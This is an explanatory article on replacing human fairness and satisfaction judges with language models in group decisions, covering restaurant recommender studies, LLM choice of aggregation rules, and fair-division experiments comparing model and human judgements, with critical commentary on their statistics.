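# Replacing human judges of fairness and satisfaction with language models in group decisions

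## Where a model can replace a human judgement in a group decision

Groups often have to choose one outcome for all their members, such as a restaurant, a division of an inheritance, the wording of a joint statement or a city budget. These decisions rest on human judgements about which options are acceptable, whom an outcome would satisfy and whether it treats everyone fairly. Instead of asking people for such a judgement, researchers now sometimes use a *stand-in model*, a learned model that predicts what people would say. Many recent stand-ins are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can generate text, including ratings and votes.

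Software that helps groups choose is much older than stand-in models. Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, trace group recommender systems (programs that suggest something to several people at once) back to MusicFX, which in 1998 picked radio stations for a gym based on the tastes of whoever was exercising there. The gym's members entered those tastes themselves, whereas a stand-in model supplies a judgement that no member has given.

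### From ratings to one outcome

A *group decision pipeline* is the sequence of steps that turns members' preferences into one outcome. It starts with collecting the preferences, as star ratings, rankings or written opinions. Next comes a set of candidate outcomes. A city already has its restaurants, whereas a joint statement has no candidates until someone drafts them. Someone or something then evaluates the candidates, and in the last step the group ends up with one of them, through a fixed formula, a vote or plain talk. (The talk matters: *Towards a Better Understanding of Negotiation* describes the group's final negotiation as essential to users' satisfaction with a group recommender and its outcome.)

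Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Carla, rate two restaurants from 1 to 5.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Restaurant B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns individual ratings or votes into a group outcome. A wins by 11 to 10 if the rule picks the highest sum, but B wins by 3 to 1 if it picks the highest minimum, which counts only the unhappiest person's rating. Both calculations are correct, but the ratings don't determine which choice the friends would call fair, and they leave out information that matters. Carla's 1 might mean that she finds the place dull, or that she has an allergy and can't eat there. Adding the ratings also assumes that Ana's 5 and Ben's 5 stand for the same amount of pleasure.

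Researchers measure *perceived fairness* by asking people how fair an outcome is, whether or not it meets a formal criterion. In *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (2023), Barile, Draws and colleagues showed 399 participants an invented group of four friends who had rated three restaurants. The first restaurant had ratings of 2, 2, 4 and 4, the second 1, 4, 4 and 4, and the third 5, 1, 1 and 1. Each participant learned which restaurant one of five aggregation rules recommended, then said how fair that recommendation was to all the members.

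The third restaurant, which wins if only the single highest rating counts, clearly did worst. Participants rated the highest-minimum rule as significantly fairer than a majority rule and a rule that counts ratings above 3, but not significantly fairer than the highest-sum rule. The highest-sum, majority and counting rules all select the second restaurant on these ratings, so the choice of restaurant can't explain any difference among them. The sentence of explanation that some participants saw could, but the explanations had no measurable effect, so chance is the more likely explanation. The results therefore show only a modest preference for the restaurant that nobody rated 1.

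Even that tendency may not hold across different decisions and groups. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) reports an earlier finding that people tend to prefer the highest-minimum rule for important choices such as cars, apartments and financial services, and averaging for restaurants and films. In a second study by Barile and colleagues, with 288 participants and more complex groups, the rule that people rated best depended on whether the group mostly agreed in its tastes, split into two camps or contained one dissenter. If no rule seems fairest in every case, a designer has a reason to want a prediction for the particular group.

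### Whose judgement, and of what

Ben could give three different answers about the restaurants. He would vote for A, which he gave a 5. He would be moderately satisfied with B, and he might call B the fairer choice for Carla's sake. A stranger who reads the table could give another answer. A stand-in model can be used to predict any one of these judgements: a person's own vote, a member's satisfaction, a member's view of fairness, or an outsider's view of fairness, and an accurate prediction of one can be a poor prediction of another.

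Group votes can differ from private taste because people vote in front of others. *Evaluating Music Recommender Systems for Groups* (2017) describes sessions in which participants played a game together and rated the background songs, first individually and then as a group. One participant privately gave a song 5 stars, then went along with a group rating of 3 without mentioning that they liked it. A model of either that person's taste or their vote would have got the other wrong. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the conclusions Jannach and colleagues draw from research on group decisions, which are that people conform, they choose what they think will please the others, and some prefer a worse outcome to a quarrel.

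Satisfaction and fairness are more closely related, but a person can be pleased to receive more and still think it unfair. In *A matter of principle or a matter of money?* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2026), 334 participants earned tokens through luck, effort and talent. A third party could then redistribute the tokens within pairs, and the participants rated the result's fairness and their satisfaction with it on 7-point scales. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together.

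The same experiment shows another difficulty in predicting a member's view of fairness. Participants first rated the division without knowing what the tokens were worth in cash. After the researchers revealed the value, participants rated the same division again, and those who had earned more now tended to find it fairer. With the first rating and several other factors held constant, each extra euro of payoff was associated with a fairness rating about 0.11 points higher and a satisfaction rating about 0.27 points higher. These shifts are small, but a model given only the division could not predict them, because neither the division nor anyone's relative position had changed.

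Outsiders have no payoff to sway them, and they also seem to apply different standards from people with a stake. In *Equity versus Equality*, Konow, Saijo and Akai (2020) compared spectators, who divided money among others, with people who had a stake in the division. The spectators favoured shares in proportion to each person's contribution. People with a stake chose divisions between proportional and equal, and those who had met and talked with their recipients moved further towards equality. Three friends choosing a restaurant seem more like that last group than like the spectators. *Unequal chances*, a study of spectators' judgements, also cites earlier work in which people affected by an unfair outcome punished it more strongly and reacted with more emotion than third parties did.

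These differences matter because outsiders are much easier to recruit. A *member rating* comes from someone who lives with the outcome, and an *outsider rating* comes from someone who only reads about the group. All the participants in Barile and colleagues' study were outsiders. Even their "satisfaction" scores were outsider ratings, since the survey asked how far they agreed that the group's members would be satisfied. A model that learns from such answers predicts an outsider's guess about how satisfied Carla would be with her evening, which may be a good guess but which only Carla can confirm.

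### Three uses, and what an error does in each

In the least intrusive use, a model replaces participants in a study. *GitSearch* (2026) describes a system that drafts notes for Community Notes, the scheme on X through which users add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Its developers had an LLM rate the helpfulness of 300 notes that people had also rated. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.449, which indicates moderate agreement. The developers used the model's ratings only for diagnosis and based their main conclusions on the human ratings.

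A model can also rank candidates before people vote on or compare them. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used an LLM to write 100 candidate notes per post and a second model to predict which one a varied set of raters would find most helpful. Human participants compared only the top candidate with an existing note.

The model's prediction can also determine the group's choice, with the group seeing only the winning option, as in the restaurant system in *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026).

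Overestimating how fair the friends would find restaurant A has different effects in each of these uses. In a study, the error produces a wrong average, but nobody has gone to a restaurant because of it, and a researcher can catch it by collecting some human ratings. In a ranking, it may put A on the shortlist and leave B off, so Carla can vote against A but not for B. If the model decides alone, Carla eats at A, which she rated 1. The error may also go unnoticed, because nobody asked the friends how fair they would find A.

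That ordering holds for the direct harm from a single error, but a misleading study that many designers rely on could easily do more total harm than one bad dinner.

### How a language model comes to judge, and why designers want it to

The simplest method is *prompting*, which means describing the situation to an LLM and asking for a verdict. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates dividing a treasure. One prompt lists ten items worth $236 in total to that pirate, gives the pirate a trophy and a jacket worth $73, when an equal quarter would be worth $59, and asks whether this share is acceptable, yes or no. The wording determines which human judgement the model has to match. This prompt casts the model as a member of the group, whereas Han and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly treated LLMs as third-party planners who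 divide goods among others.

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Each example pairs a situation, such as a table of restaurant ratings and a recommendation, with the rating that a real person gave. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to produce that person's answer. The method needs human ratings, which are scarce. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the available human judgements about dividing goods, the models mostly moved towards the most common answer instead of reproducing the spread of opinion. A stand-in for a human judge does not have to be a language model. *Supernotes* predicts ratings with a smaller neural network, trained on millions of past ratings, that takes numerical summaries of the post, the note and the rater as inputs.

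Designers want speed, lower cost and an estimate that arrives before anyone has to live with the outcome. Waterschoot and colleagues emphasise the last point, because user studies can establish how people perceive a recommendation, but a running system can't commission one for every group it serves. Money is not always the obstacle, since Barile and colleagues paid each participant only £0.63 for about three minutes' work in their first study. But repeating a study for each new group is impractical, and the difficulty grows when software writes the options. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, point out that nobody can have stated a preference in advance about a text an LLM has just written, so a process that generates new options has to extrapolate from what people said earlier. Voters' time is also scarce. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, proposes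 "voting avatars", programs that debate and vote on behalf of each citizen, and cites an electronic vote on the renovation of a Madrid square in which 8 per cent of those eligible took part.

The time saved can shrink in practice. The restaurant system of Waterschoot and colleagues runs its model 30 times for each group, which takes several minutes on some hardware. Three friends could probably discuss the choice in that time. Jannach and colleagues are optimistic about LLMs, but they want a system to help members exchange views, not to judge which options merit attention. Members also need to find the process itself plausible, fair and transparent, they add, and predicting a rating correctly is not enough to ensure that.

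Researchers have nonetheless tried replacing human judgement with models in five kinds of decision. Models have rated restaurant choices for fairness and satisfaction, judged divisions of goods, predicted which wording a divided group would endorse, and formed simulated juries to select fact-checking notes. They have also voted on behalf of absent people, such as the stakeholders of a food-rescue programme and citizens who do not vote.

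## Choosing a restaurant for a group with models trained to rate fairness and satisfaction

If restaurant A has the highest sum of ratings and restaurant B has the highest minimum, the group has to choose which rule to follow. It could leave that choice to an LLM by giving it the ratings and asking where to eat. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) reports that LLM recommendations often resembled those of the highest-sum rule, while the accompanying explanations typically described averaging. This mismatch is harmless by itself if everyone has rated every restaurant, because the same restaurant then has the highest sum and the highest average, but it is still a reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how the model reached its choice.

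A designer can instead tell the LLM which rule to apply. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested four LLMs this way and compared their answers with those of ordinary code that applied the rule. According to Du's summary in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), the models' performance depended on how complex the group was and how the prompt presented the ratings. Arithmetic seems to be less of a problem for newer models, at least on small tables. Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 250 tables in which two people rated five options, and all three models applied both the highest-sum and the highest-minimum rule without a mistake.

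The harder problem is choosing which rule to use. Du's main experiment included 1,200 tables on which those two rules disagree. When the prompt didn't indicate who should choose the rule, the models named a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the users kept that choice for themselves, the models named a single option in only one of 3,600 responses. In the rest, they set out what different approaches would recommend and asked the users how to combine their preferences. The prompt had told the models to consult the users, so this mostly shows that they follow instructions. When free to choose, different models favoured the two rules in different proportions, so the choice of restaurant could depend on which company's model the friends asked.

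A designer who wants software to choose the rule therefore needs a standard for a good choice. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot and colleagues use predicted human ratings. Ordinary code works out what each of six rules would recommend, a fine-tuned language model predicts how people would rate each recommendation, and the group gets the recommendation with the best predicted ratings.

### Six rules and four types of group

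Suppose that Dan and Eva join Ana, Ben and Carla, and that the five friends rate three restaurants.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant P | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Restaurant Q | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Restaurant R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The six rules split three ways on these ratings, and one of them can recommend any of the restaurants.

| Rule | What it recommends | Choice here |
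|---|---|---|
| Additive utilitarian (highest sum) | The restaurant with the highest sum of ratings | R, with 15 |
| Least misery (highest minimum) | The restaurant whose lowest rating is highest | R, with 3 |
| Most pleasure | The restaurant with the highest single rating | P, because of Ana's 5 |
| Approval voting | The restaurant with the most ratings above a threshold, here 3 | Q, with three |
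| Majority | The restaurant whose most common rating is highest | Q, with 4 |
| Fairness (turn-taking) | The restaurant that members pick when they choose in turn | P if Ana goes first, Q if Ben does, R if Dan does |

Researchers call the last rule "fairness", but the name refers to a procedure, and people may not find the result fair. "Turn-taking" is a less confusing name.

The researchers also distinguish four types of group by how similar the members' tastes are. Members of a *uniform* group have similar tastes, and members of a *divergent* group have different ones. In a *minority* group, one member's tastes differ from those of the others, who largely agree. A *coalitional* group has two camps, with similar tastes within each camp and different tastes between them.

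In the 288-person survey by Barile and colleagues, the best-rated rule varied with the type of group. The most pleasure rule did badly for minority groups but was among the best for uniform ones, where a restaurant that delights one friend will probably please the rest. Turn-taking did well for coalitional groups, presumably because each camp gets its way some of the time, and the highest-sum rule did best for divergent groups. An adaptive system therefore tries to change the rule to suit the group.

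### Training a judge on 890 sets of ratings

The same survey supplied the human data for the new models. Each participant read about four invented groups, one of each type. Each group consisted of five friends who had rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5 and had already visited the top three on the rule's list, so the system recommended the fourth. Participants rated from −3 to 3 how much they agreed that the recommendation was fair to all the members (*fairness*), that the members would be satisfied with it (*satisfaction*) and that the members would agree on it (*consensus*). The 288 participants produced 1,152 sets of three ratings.

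Recommending the fourth choice suits turn-taking, a rule designed for repeated decisions, and puts more weight on the lower part of each list than a single dinner would. It may also make the results depend on how software breaks ties. As *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* notes, least misery and most pleasure tend to leave many options tied when groups are complex, so either rule may have no clear fourth choice.

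The data set also covers fewer situations than its size suggests. Six rules and four group types make 24 combinations, and 48 people judged each one, giving 1,152 sets of ratings. Barile and colleagues describe a ratings table that changed only with the group type, which would mean that all these judgments concern just four invented groups. A model could learn a good deal from them about how people use the scale and how they disagree about the same case, but its training data would include very little variety in groups.

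Waterschoot and colleagues used 262 of the sets for testing and the other 890 for training. Because 890 examples is few for fine-tuning, they used a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to write reasons for the ratings. They gave it the group's table, the recommendation and a real participant's score, and prompted it to justify the score in two or three sentences that mentioned individual members. They collected an average of about six justifications per case, which turned the 890 cases into 5,318 training examples.

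The extra examples contain no extra human judgements. If a participant gave a recommendation a 2 for fairness, all the justifications lead to that same 2. DeepSeek, not the participant, generated these possible reasons for the score. Training on them may still help by teaching a small model to refer to the relevant parts of the table before it produces a number. The researchers describe it as a bridge towards training on reasons that participants have written.

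They then fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which have about 8 billion and 7 billion adjustable numbers. They trained only a small set of added numbers, which takes much less computing power than updating the original ones. The models were trained to reproduce the justification and the scores, but not the question. The resulting models, *Judgmental Llama* and *Judgmental OLMo*, read a group's ratings and a recommendation, then write a short justification and give three scores.

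### Measuring the distance between two sets of ratings

To test the models, Waterschoot and colleagues generated 1,180 new group scenarios with the original survey's procedure and had each model rate them. They compared the distribution of each model's ratings with that of the human survey using the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

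When two lists of ratings have the same length, we can calculate the distance between them by sorting both from lowest to highest, pairing the ratings in order, and averaging the absolute differences. If four people give ratings of −2, 0, 1 and 3, and a model gives 1 every time, the differences are 3, 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1.5 points. A second model that gives −1, 0, 2 and 3 is only 0.5 points away because its ratings are spread out much like the people's.

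The results for the untuned and tuned models were as follows, with the human averages in the last row.

| | Fairness: distance | Fairness: mean | Satisfaction: distance | Satisfaction: mean | Consensus: distance | Consensus: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 1.57 | 1.82 | 1.06 | 0.76 | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| Untuned OLMo | 0.88 | −0.18 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Judgmental Llama | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
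| Judgmental OLMo | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| People | | 0.55 | | 0.50 | | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning brought each model's ratings closer to people's on all three measures. Untuned Llama was especially far off on fairness because it rated nearly everything as fair and hardly varied its scores (a standard deviation of 0.54 points, against 1.74 for people). Judgmental OLMo came closest on every measure, and its standard deviations of 1.55 to 1.59 were near the human values of 1.58 to 1.74.

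The choice of starting model also seems to matter, because untuned OLMo was closer to people on fairness (0.88) than Judgmental Llama was (0.96). That complicates the researchers' conclusion that scale can't replace good training data, although they also mention other experiments where untuned models of up to 235 billion parameters consistently did worse than fine-tuned ones.

One row of the published table also contains numbers that can't all be correct. The distance between two sets of ratings can't be smaller than the gap between their means, but for untuned Llama on consensus the means are 1.18 points apart and the distance is 1.09. The mean and standard deviation in that row are identical to those for fairness, so someone may have copied them by mistake. The error doesn't affect the figures for Judgmental OLMo, the model that later chose restaurants.

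### Why matching the spread is not enough

A system that chooses restaurants has to give the higher score to the better restaurant. The Wasserstein distance ignores which score belongs to which restaurant, so it can't show whether a model does this.

A program that shuffled all 1,152 human sets of ratings and assigned them to the scenarios at random would produce ratings with exactly the same distribution as the human ones. Its distance from people would therefore be zero, even though it would choose the group's restaurant at random.

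Conversely, a model can score poorly on distance and still make perfect choices, as a small example with two restaurants shows.

| | Restaurant X | Restaurant Y | Distance from people | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 2 | −1 | | X |
| Swapped ratings | −1 | 2 | 0 | Y |
| Ratings one point too low | 1 | −2 | 1 | X |

The swapped ratings have a perfect distance but lead to the wrong restaurant. Lowering every rating by one point keeps the options in the same order, so it still leads to the right restaurant, even though the distance is worse than any in Judgmental OLMo's row.

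The other statistics in the paper don't rule out shuffling either. Waterschoot and colleagues report that Judgmental OLMo's fairness, satisfaction and consensus scores correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.78, much as the human scores do (0.71 to 0.83). A program that shuffled the human ratings but kept each participant's three ratings together would reproduce the human correlations, mean and standard deviation exactly.

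Comparing the model's scores with people's case by case would reveal the difference, but the 1,180 new scenarios had no human ratings. The 262 sets of ratings kept for testing did have human scores, and the researchers used them to choose which version of each model to keep. The researchers don't report how often the model's scores matched people's on those 262 sets.

Judgmental OLMo does not necessarily shuffle ratings, but a good distance is possible with either useful or useless choices, so evidence that its choices are useful has to come from elsewhere. Waterschoot and colleagues look for that evidence in a user study of the restaurants the system chose.

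### From predicted scores to a recommendation

The system first applies all six rules to a group's ratings. Judgmental OLMo then assesses each rule's recommendation five times, to imitate five survey participants. These assessments can differ because the model's output is partly random. The system averages them, which reduces the effect of one odd score but not of a mistake that all five share.

The system then averages predicted fairness, satisfaction and consensus for each rule, and uses the recommendation from the rule with the highest average. In the version the researchers tested, high predicted satisfaction could therefore make up for somewhat lower predicted fairness. A designer could use fairness alone, but the researchers argue that the choice of measure should make little difference because the three usually rise and fall together.

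The user study had 16 new scenarios, four for each type of group. The system selected the highest-sum rule for six of them, turn-taking for four, least misery and most pleasure for two each, and approval voting and majority for one each. It selected only the highest-sum rule and turn-taking for minority groups, but a different rule for each of the four coalitional groups. Both selections of most pleasure were for uniform groups, where the earlier survey had found that rule to work well.

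Those selections are some evidence against random choice. If a program that shuffled ratings selected most pleasure twice in the 16 scenarios, both selections would fall on uniform groups only about one time in twenty, because the program would be equally likely to select that rule for any type of group. A further run on 40 groups adds little, because the researchers contradict themselves in describing it. They report that the system used most pleasure only for uniform groups, in three cases out of ten, but also that it chose all six rules at least once for coalitional groups. Nobody rated the recommendations for those 40 groups either, so the run could show at most that the model's choices depend on the type of group, not that its recommendations are good.

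### What people thought of the choices

Waterschoot and colleagues recruited 284 people online and assigned them to seven conditions, with about 40 people in each. In six conditions, a single rule produced every recommendation, and in the seventh, participants saw what the model had selected. Each participant rated one group of each type, using the same three statements as in the original survey. The average ratings were as follows.

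| Source of the recommendation | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's selection | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highest sum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's selections had the highest averages for fairness and consensus, and came a close second to turn-taking for satisfaction. (In their abstract, the researchers credit the method with the highest scores for satisfaction and consensus. Their introduction, results and conclusion all name fairness and consensus, which is what the table supports.)

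Averages from about 40 people can differ by chance, so the researchers tested whether the differences among the seven conditions were larger than chance would easily produce. Because each extra test raises the risk of a false positive, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, the number of measures tested, and required a p-value below 0.017. The differences met that threshold for consensus (p = 0.012) but not for fairness (p = 0.068) or satisfaction (p = 0.032). On the measure where the model had its largest lead, the study therefore can't rule out that all seven sources of recommendations are equally good on average.

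The interaction between the source of the recommendation and the type of group was clearer, with p below 0.001 for all three measures, meaning that the best source differs from one type of group to another. This supports adapting the rule to the group, whether or not a language model does the adapting. The type of group also had a large effect of its own, much larger than that of the source, and some groups are hard to please with any rule.

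The model significantly outperformed individual rules in ten comparisons. Across all groups, people rated its choices as fairer than the majority rule's and more likely to bring consensus than the most pleasure rule's. For coalitional groups, it beat approval voting on fairness, satisfaction and consensus, and the highest-sum rule on fairness and consensus. For minority groups, it beat the majority rule on satisfaction and consensus, and the most pleasure rule on satisfaction.

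With six rules, four group types and three measures, there are 72 possible comparisons within group types, and about one would pass the 0.017 threshold by chance. Chance might therefore explain one of the eight wins at that level, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

The researchers report no significant advantage for the model over turn-taking or least misery on any measure, either overall or for any type of group. The comparison with turn-taking matters most to a designer, because turn-taking was the strongest fixed rule for fairness and satisfaction and needs no language model. The model scored 0.21 points higher than turn-taking for fairness, 0.07 higher for consensus, and 0.02 lower for satisfaction. With about 160 ratings per condition and a standard deviation near 1.7, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.2.

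### How far the user study answers the objection

Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the user study can distinguish the model from a program that shuffles ratings, because participants rated the restaurants that the system selected. Such a program would pick among the six rules at random, so it should score about their average: 0.38 for fairness, 0.42 for satisfaction and 0.52 for consensus. Judgmental OLMo's selections scored 0.82, 0.68 and 0.81. Waterschoot and colleagues did not test this comparison, but together with the pattern of selections, it makes pure chance an unlikely explanation for the model's behavior.

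Beating random selection is easy when some of the rules are known to be weak. A system could do it by avoiding most pleasure except in uniform groups and mostly using turn-taking and the highest sum, which is roughly what this one did. A designer could write such a policy in a few lines from the earlier survey's findings, with turn-taking for uniform and coalitional groups and the highest sum for the rest. The user study didn't test a policy like this, so it isn't clear whether the language model adds anything to a lookup table based on the same human data. Any advantage would have to come from groups of the same type that need different rules, such as the study's four coalitional groups, for which the model selected four different rules.

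The design also makes some of the differences hard to interpret. The model selected the highest-sum rule for six scenarios, so participants in its condition saw the same recommendations for those scenarios as participants in the highest-sum condition. Any difference between the two groups' ratings of those scenarios comes from having asked different people. The model can only do better or worse than the highest-sum rule in the other ten scenarios, and even there the rule it selected may recommend the same restaurant.

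Ten scenarios, or even 16, is a small sample of groups. The statistical tests allow for the chance that other participants would have answered differently, but include no term for the individual scenario, so they can't show how much the results would change with other ratings tables. The tables seem to matter. In the earlier survey, people rated the majority rule as significantly fairer than approval voting. In the new study, it scored slightly below approval voting and tied for last place, although the researchers used the same procedure to generate the groups.

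The data for a better test may already exist. About ten participants rated each of the 96 recommendations (six rules applied to 16 scenarios). Averaging the ratings for each recommendation would show which rule people preferred for each group and whether the model also scored that rule highest. Averages of ten ratings would be noisy, but across all 96 recommendations a good judge's scores should still be clearly related to them, whereas a program that shuffled ratings would produce scores with no relationship to them. Waterschoot and colleagues report averages by condition instead of by recommendation.

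### Ratings from people who will not be at the dinner

The participants in both the original survey and the new user study were outsiders who weren't going to the dinner. Even a model that always selected the restaurant its survey participants liked best would therefore be satisfying outsiders rather than the diners.

Using outsiders for both training and testing hides any difference between their judgments and those of the group's members. If outsiders underestimate how much Carla minds being outvoted, the model will learn to underestimate it too, and the participants in the user study will approve of the resulting choice. Repeating the study with more outsiders would not reveal the error.

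The size of the gap between outsiders' ratings and group members' ratings is uncertain. Outside assessors have estimated users' preferences with high accuracy when recommendations were for individuals, which is somewhat encouraging. But predicting whether one person will like something is different from predicting whether five people will accept a compromise. Barile and colleagues expected that members might give different ratings from outsiders, especially when the recommendation isn't the best option for the person rating it, but they asked only outsiders and so couldn't check. In experiments by Konow and colleagues on dividing money, people with a stake chose differently from spectators, which suggests that this expectation was right.

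Members also have information that a ratings table leaves out. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* describes research on groups in which a member, typically the person who had set up the decision, explained why they had selected an option. These explanations contributed to higher satisfaction with the final decision. An outsider who sees only five rows of numbers has no such explanation, and neither does a model trained on that outsider's ratings. The explanations in the surveys by Barile and colleagues only described the rule, and they had no measurable effect on outsiders' ratings. The two results are compatible because a friend's reason for choosing a restaurant differs from a description of a formula. Together, they suggest that a study with invented friends misses part of what makes a choice acceptable.

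Researchers can collect ratings from real groups. *Evaluating Music Recommender Systems for Groups* criticises building artificial groups by merging individuals' preferences, and instead records the individual and shared preferences of actual groups. A similar data set for restaurants would need each member's view of the recommendation's fairness, ideally both before and after the meal. Jannach and colleagues see promise in a cheaper alternative, simulating the members with LLM-based agents that each have their own preferences, personality and negotiation strategy. The simulated judge would then be a member of the group rather than an outside observer, but somebody would still have to compare the simulated members with real ones.

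Waterschoot and colleagues plan to collect people's written reasons along with their scores, and to cover more than restaurants. Both changes would address weaknesses in the training data. But if the new participants are again strangers reading about invented groups, the data still won't show how strangers' ratings differ from group members' ratings.

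## Whether models and people call the same division of goods fair

The restaurant model learned from people who read about a dinner they were not part of. Studies of dividing goods can instead place respondents in the group by asking whether "your" share is acceptable. These studies also have exact criteria of fairness, so researchers can check whether a person or a model follows one.

### Five formal criteria

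Suppose *n* people divide a set *M* of goods that can't be split, such as the contents of a house. Person *i* values a set of goods *S* at $v_i(S)$ and receives the bundle $A_i$. Values are *additive*, so a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its items. A division meets a criterion if the condition below holds for every person *i*.

| Criterion | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$ for every other person *j* | Nobody would rather have someone else's bundle |
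| Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) | $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\})$ for some good *g* in $A_j$ | Any envy disappears once one item leaves the envied bundle |
| Proportionality | $v_i(A_i) \ge \frac{1}{n} v_i(M)$ | Each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total, by their own values |
| Proportionality up to one good (PROP1) | $v_i(A_i \cup \{g\}) \ge \frac{1}{n} v_i(M)$ for some good *g* outside $A_i$ | One more item would bring each person up to a proportional share |
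| Maximin share | $v_i(A_i) \ge \max_{(T_1,\dots,T_n)} \min_j v_i(T_j)$ | Each person gets at least what they could secure by making the piles and choosing last |

(A proportional division also counts as PROP1, even if someone already has everything and no item is left to add.)

The last formula is easier to follow as a game. You sort all the goods into *n* piles, knowing that everyone else will pick first and leave you the worst one. You would make that pile as good as you can, and its value to you is your maximin share.

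An envy-free division is always proportional, because if you like your bundle at least as much as each of the others, it is worth at least the average to you. A proportional division also gives everyone at least their maximin share, since the worst bundle in a division can't be worth more than the average.

Some sets of goods make the strong criteria impossible to meet. For example, four heirs might each value a diamond at 70 and three trinkets at 10 apiece. A proportional share is 25, and no division gives that much to all four. If each heir takes one item, the three without the diamond envy the one who has it. This division still meets EF1 because removing the diamond would end the envy, PROP1 because adding the diamond to a trinket would bring that heir to 80, and the maximin share because that share is only 10. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Theory and Perception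 in Fair Division* that when values are additive, people can always find a division that meets EF1 and PROP1. Even then, a division that gives everyone their maximin share may not exist.

### Two pirates

The pirate in Han and colleagues' prompt has a trophy and a jacket worth 73 out of the treasure's total of 236. That is more than a quarter of the total (59), so the share is proportional and therefore also satisfies PROP1 and the maximin share.

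Envy-freeness is harder to judge because it depends on how the other three split the remaining eight items, which the prompt leaves out. Those items are worth 163 to this pirate, whose own share is worth 73. If the other bundles are worth 58, 43 and 62 to this pirate, there is nothing to envy. But if one of the other three took the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, that bundle is worth 101 to this pirate, who would prefer it. A share worth less than 59 guarantees envy, because some other bundle must be worth more, and a share worth 118 or more rules it out. For any share in between, nobody can check for envy without seeing the other bundles.

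A second prompt from the same study does show them. The pirate values the whole treasure at 241, their own bundle at 58, and the other bundles at 17, 73 and 93. A proportional share would be 60.25, so 58 falls 2.25 short, and the pirate envies two of the other bundles. Yet the share passes every weaker test from the pirate's side. Removing the best item from each envied bundle would leave 25 and 53, adding the diamond to the pirate's own bundle would bring it to 98, and the maximin share is 57. A share of 58 is therefore good enough by some criteria but not by others, and people and models tend to judge shares of this kind differently.

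### Asking people and models the same questions

Hosseini, Kavner and their co-authors collected the human answers in the spring of 2024 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They gave each of 150 people ten problems, each with four pirates and ten items, and drew the values at random from 1 to 50. Each person was in one of five treatments.

| Treatment | Bundles shown | Values shown | Question |
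|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own only | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | All | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | All | Own | Keep your bundle or swap? |
| 4 | All | Own, and some of the others' | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | All | Own, and some of the others' | Keep your bundle or swap? |

In treatments 3 and 5, the researchers counted a decision to keep the bundle as a judgement that it was fair.

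Han and colleagues then ran each model 150 times, once for each participant. In each run, the model answered that person's ten questions in the original order, with the earlier questions and its own answers kept in the prompt. This gave 1,500 answers per model, each paired with a person's answer to the same question. The restaurant study lacked this case-by-case comparison.

The models matched the individual answers between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. Phi-4-14B, the smallest of the seven models in the main comparison, matched them most often, and DeepSeek-R1, which is almost fifty times larger, matched them least often. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, reached 61 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro are advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but none of them did better than Phi-4. The models differ in much more than size, so the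 comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, but it gives no reason to expect that a bigger model will match the answers more often.

People disagree, so no predictor could match all their answers. Han and colleagues use a baseline that gives the *modal answer*, the most common answer people gave to each question. It matched 81 per cent of the 310 answers they had set aside for testing. That figure is inflated, because only about four people answered each question and the baseline seems to have been scored on the same answers it came from. If four people answered yes or no by flipping coins, their most common answer would still match 69 per cent of the flips on average.

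When the researchers compared the two forms of question, people called their share acceptable 73 per cent of the time. A program that always answered yes would therefore match 73 per cent of their answers without reading the list of goods. GPT-5.6-Terra answered yes 30 per cent of the time. Even if people had also accepted every share it accepted, it would have matched only 57 per cent of their answers.

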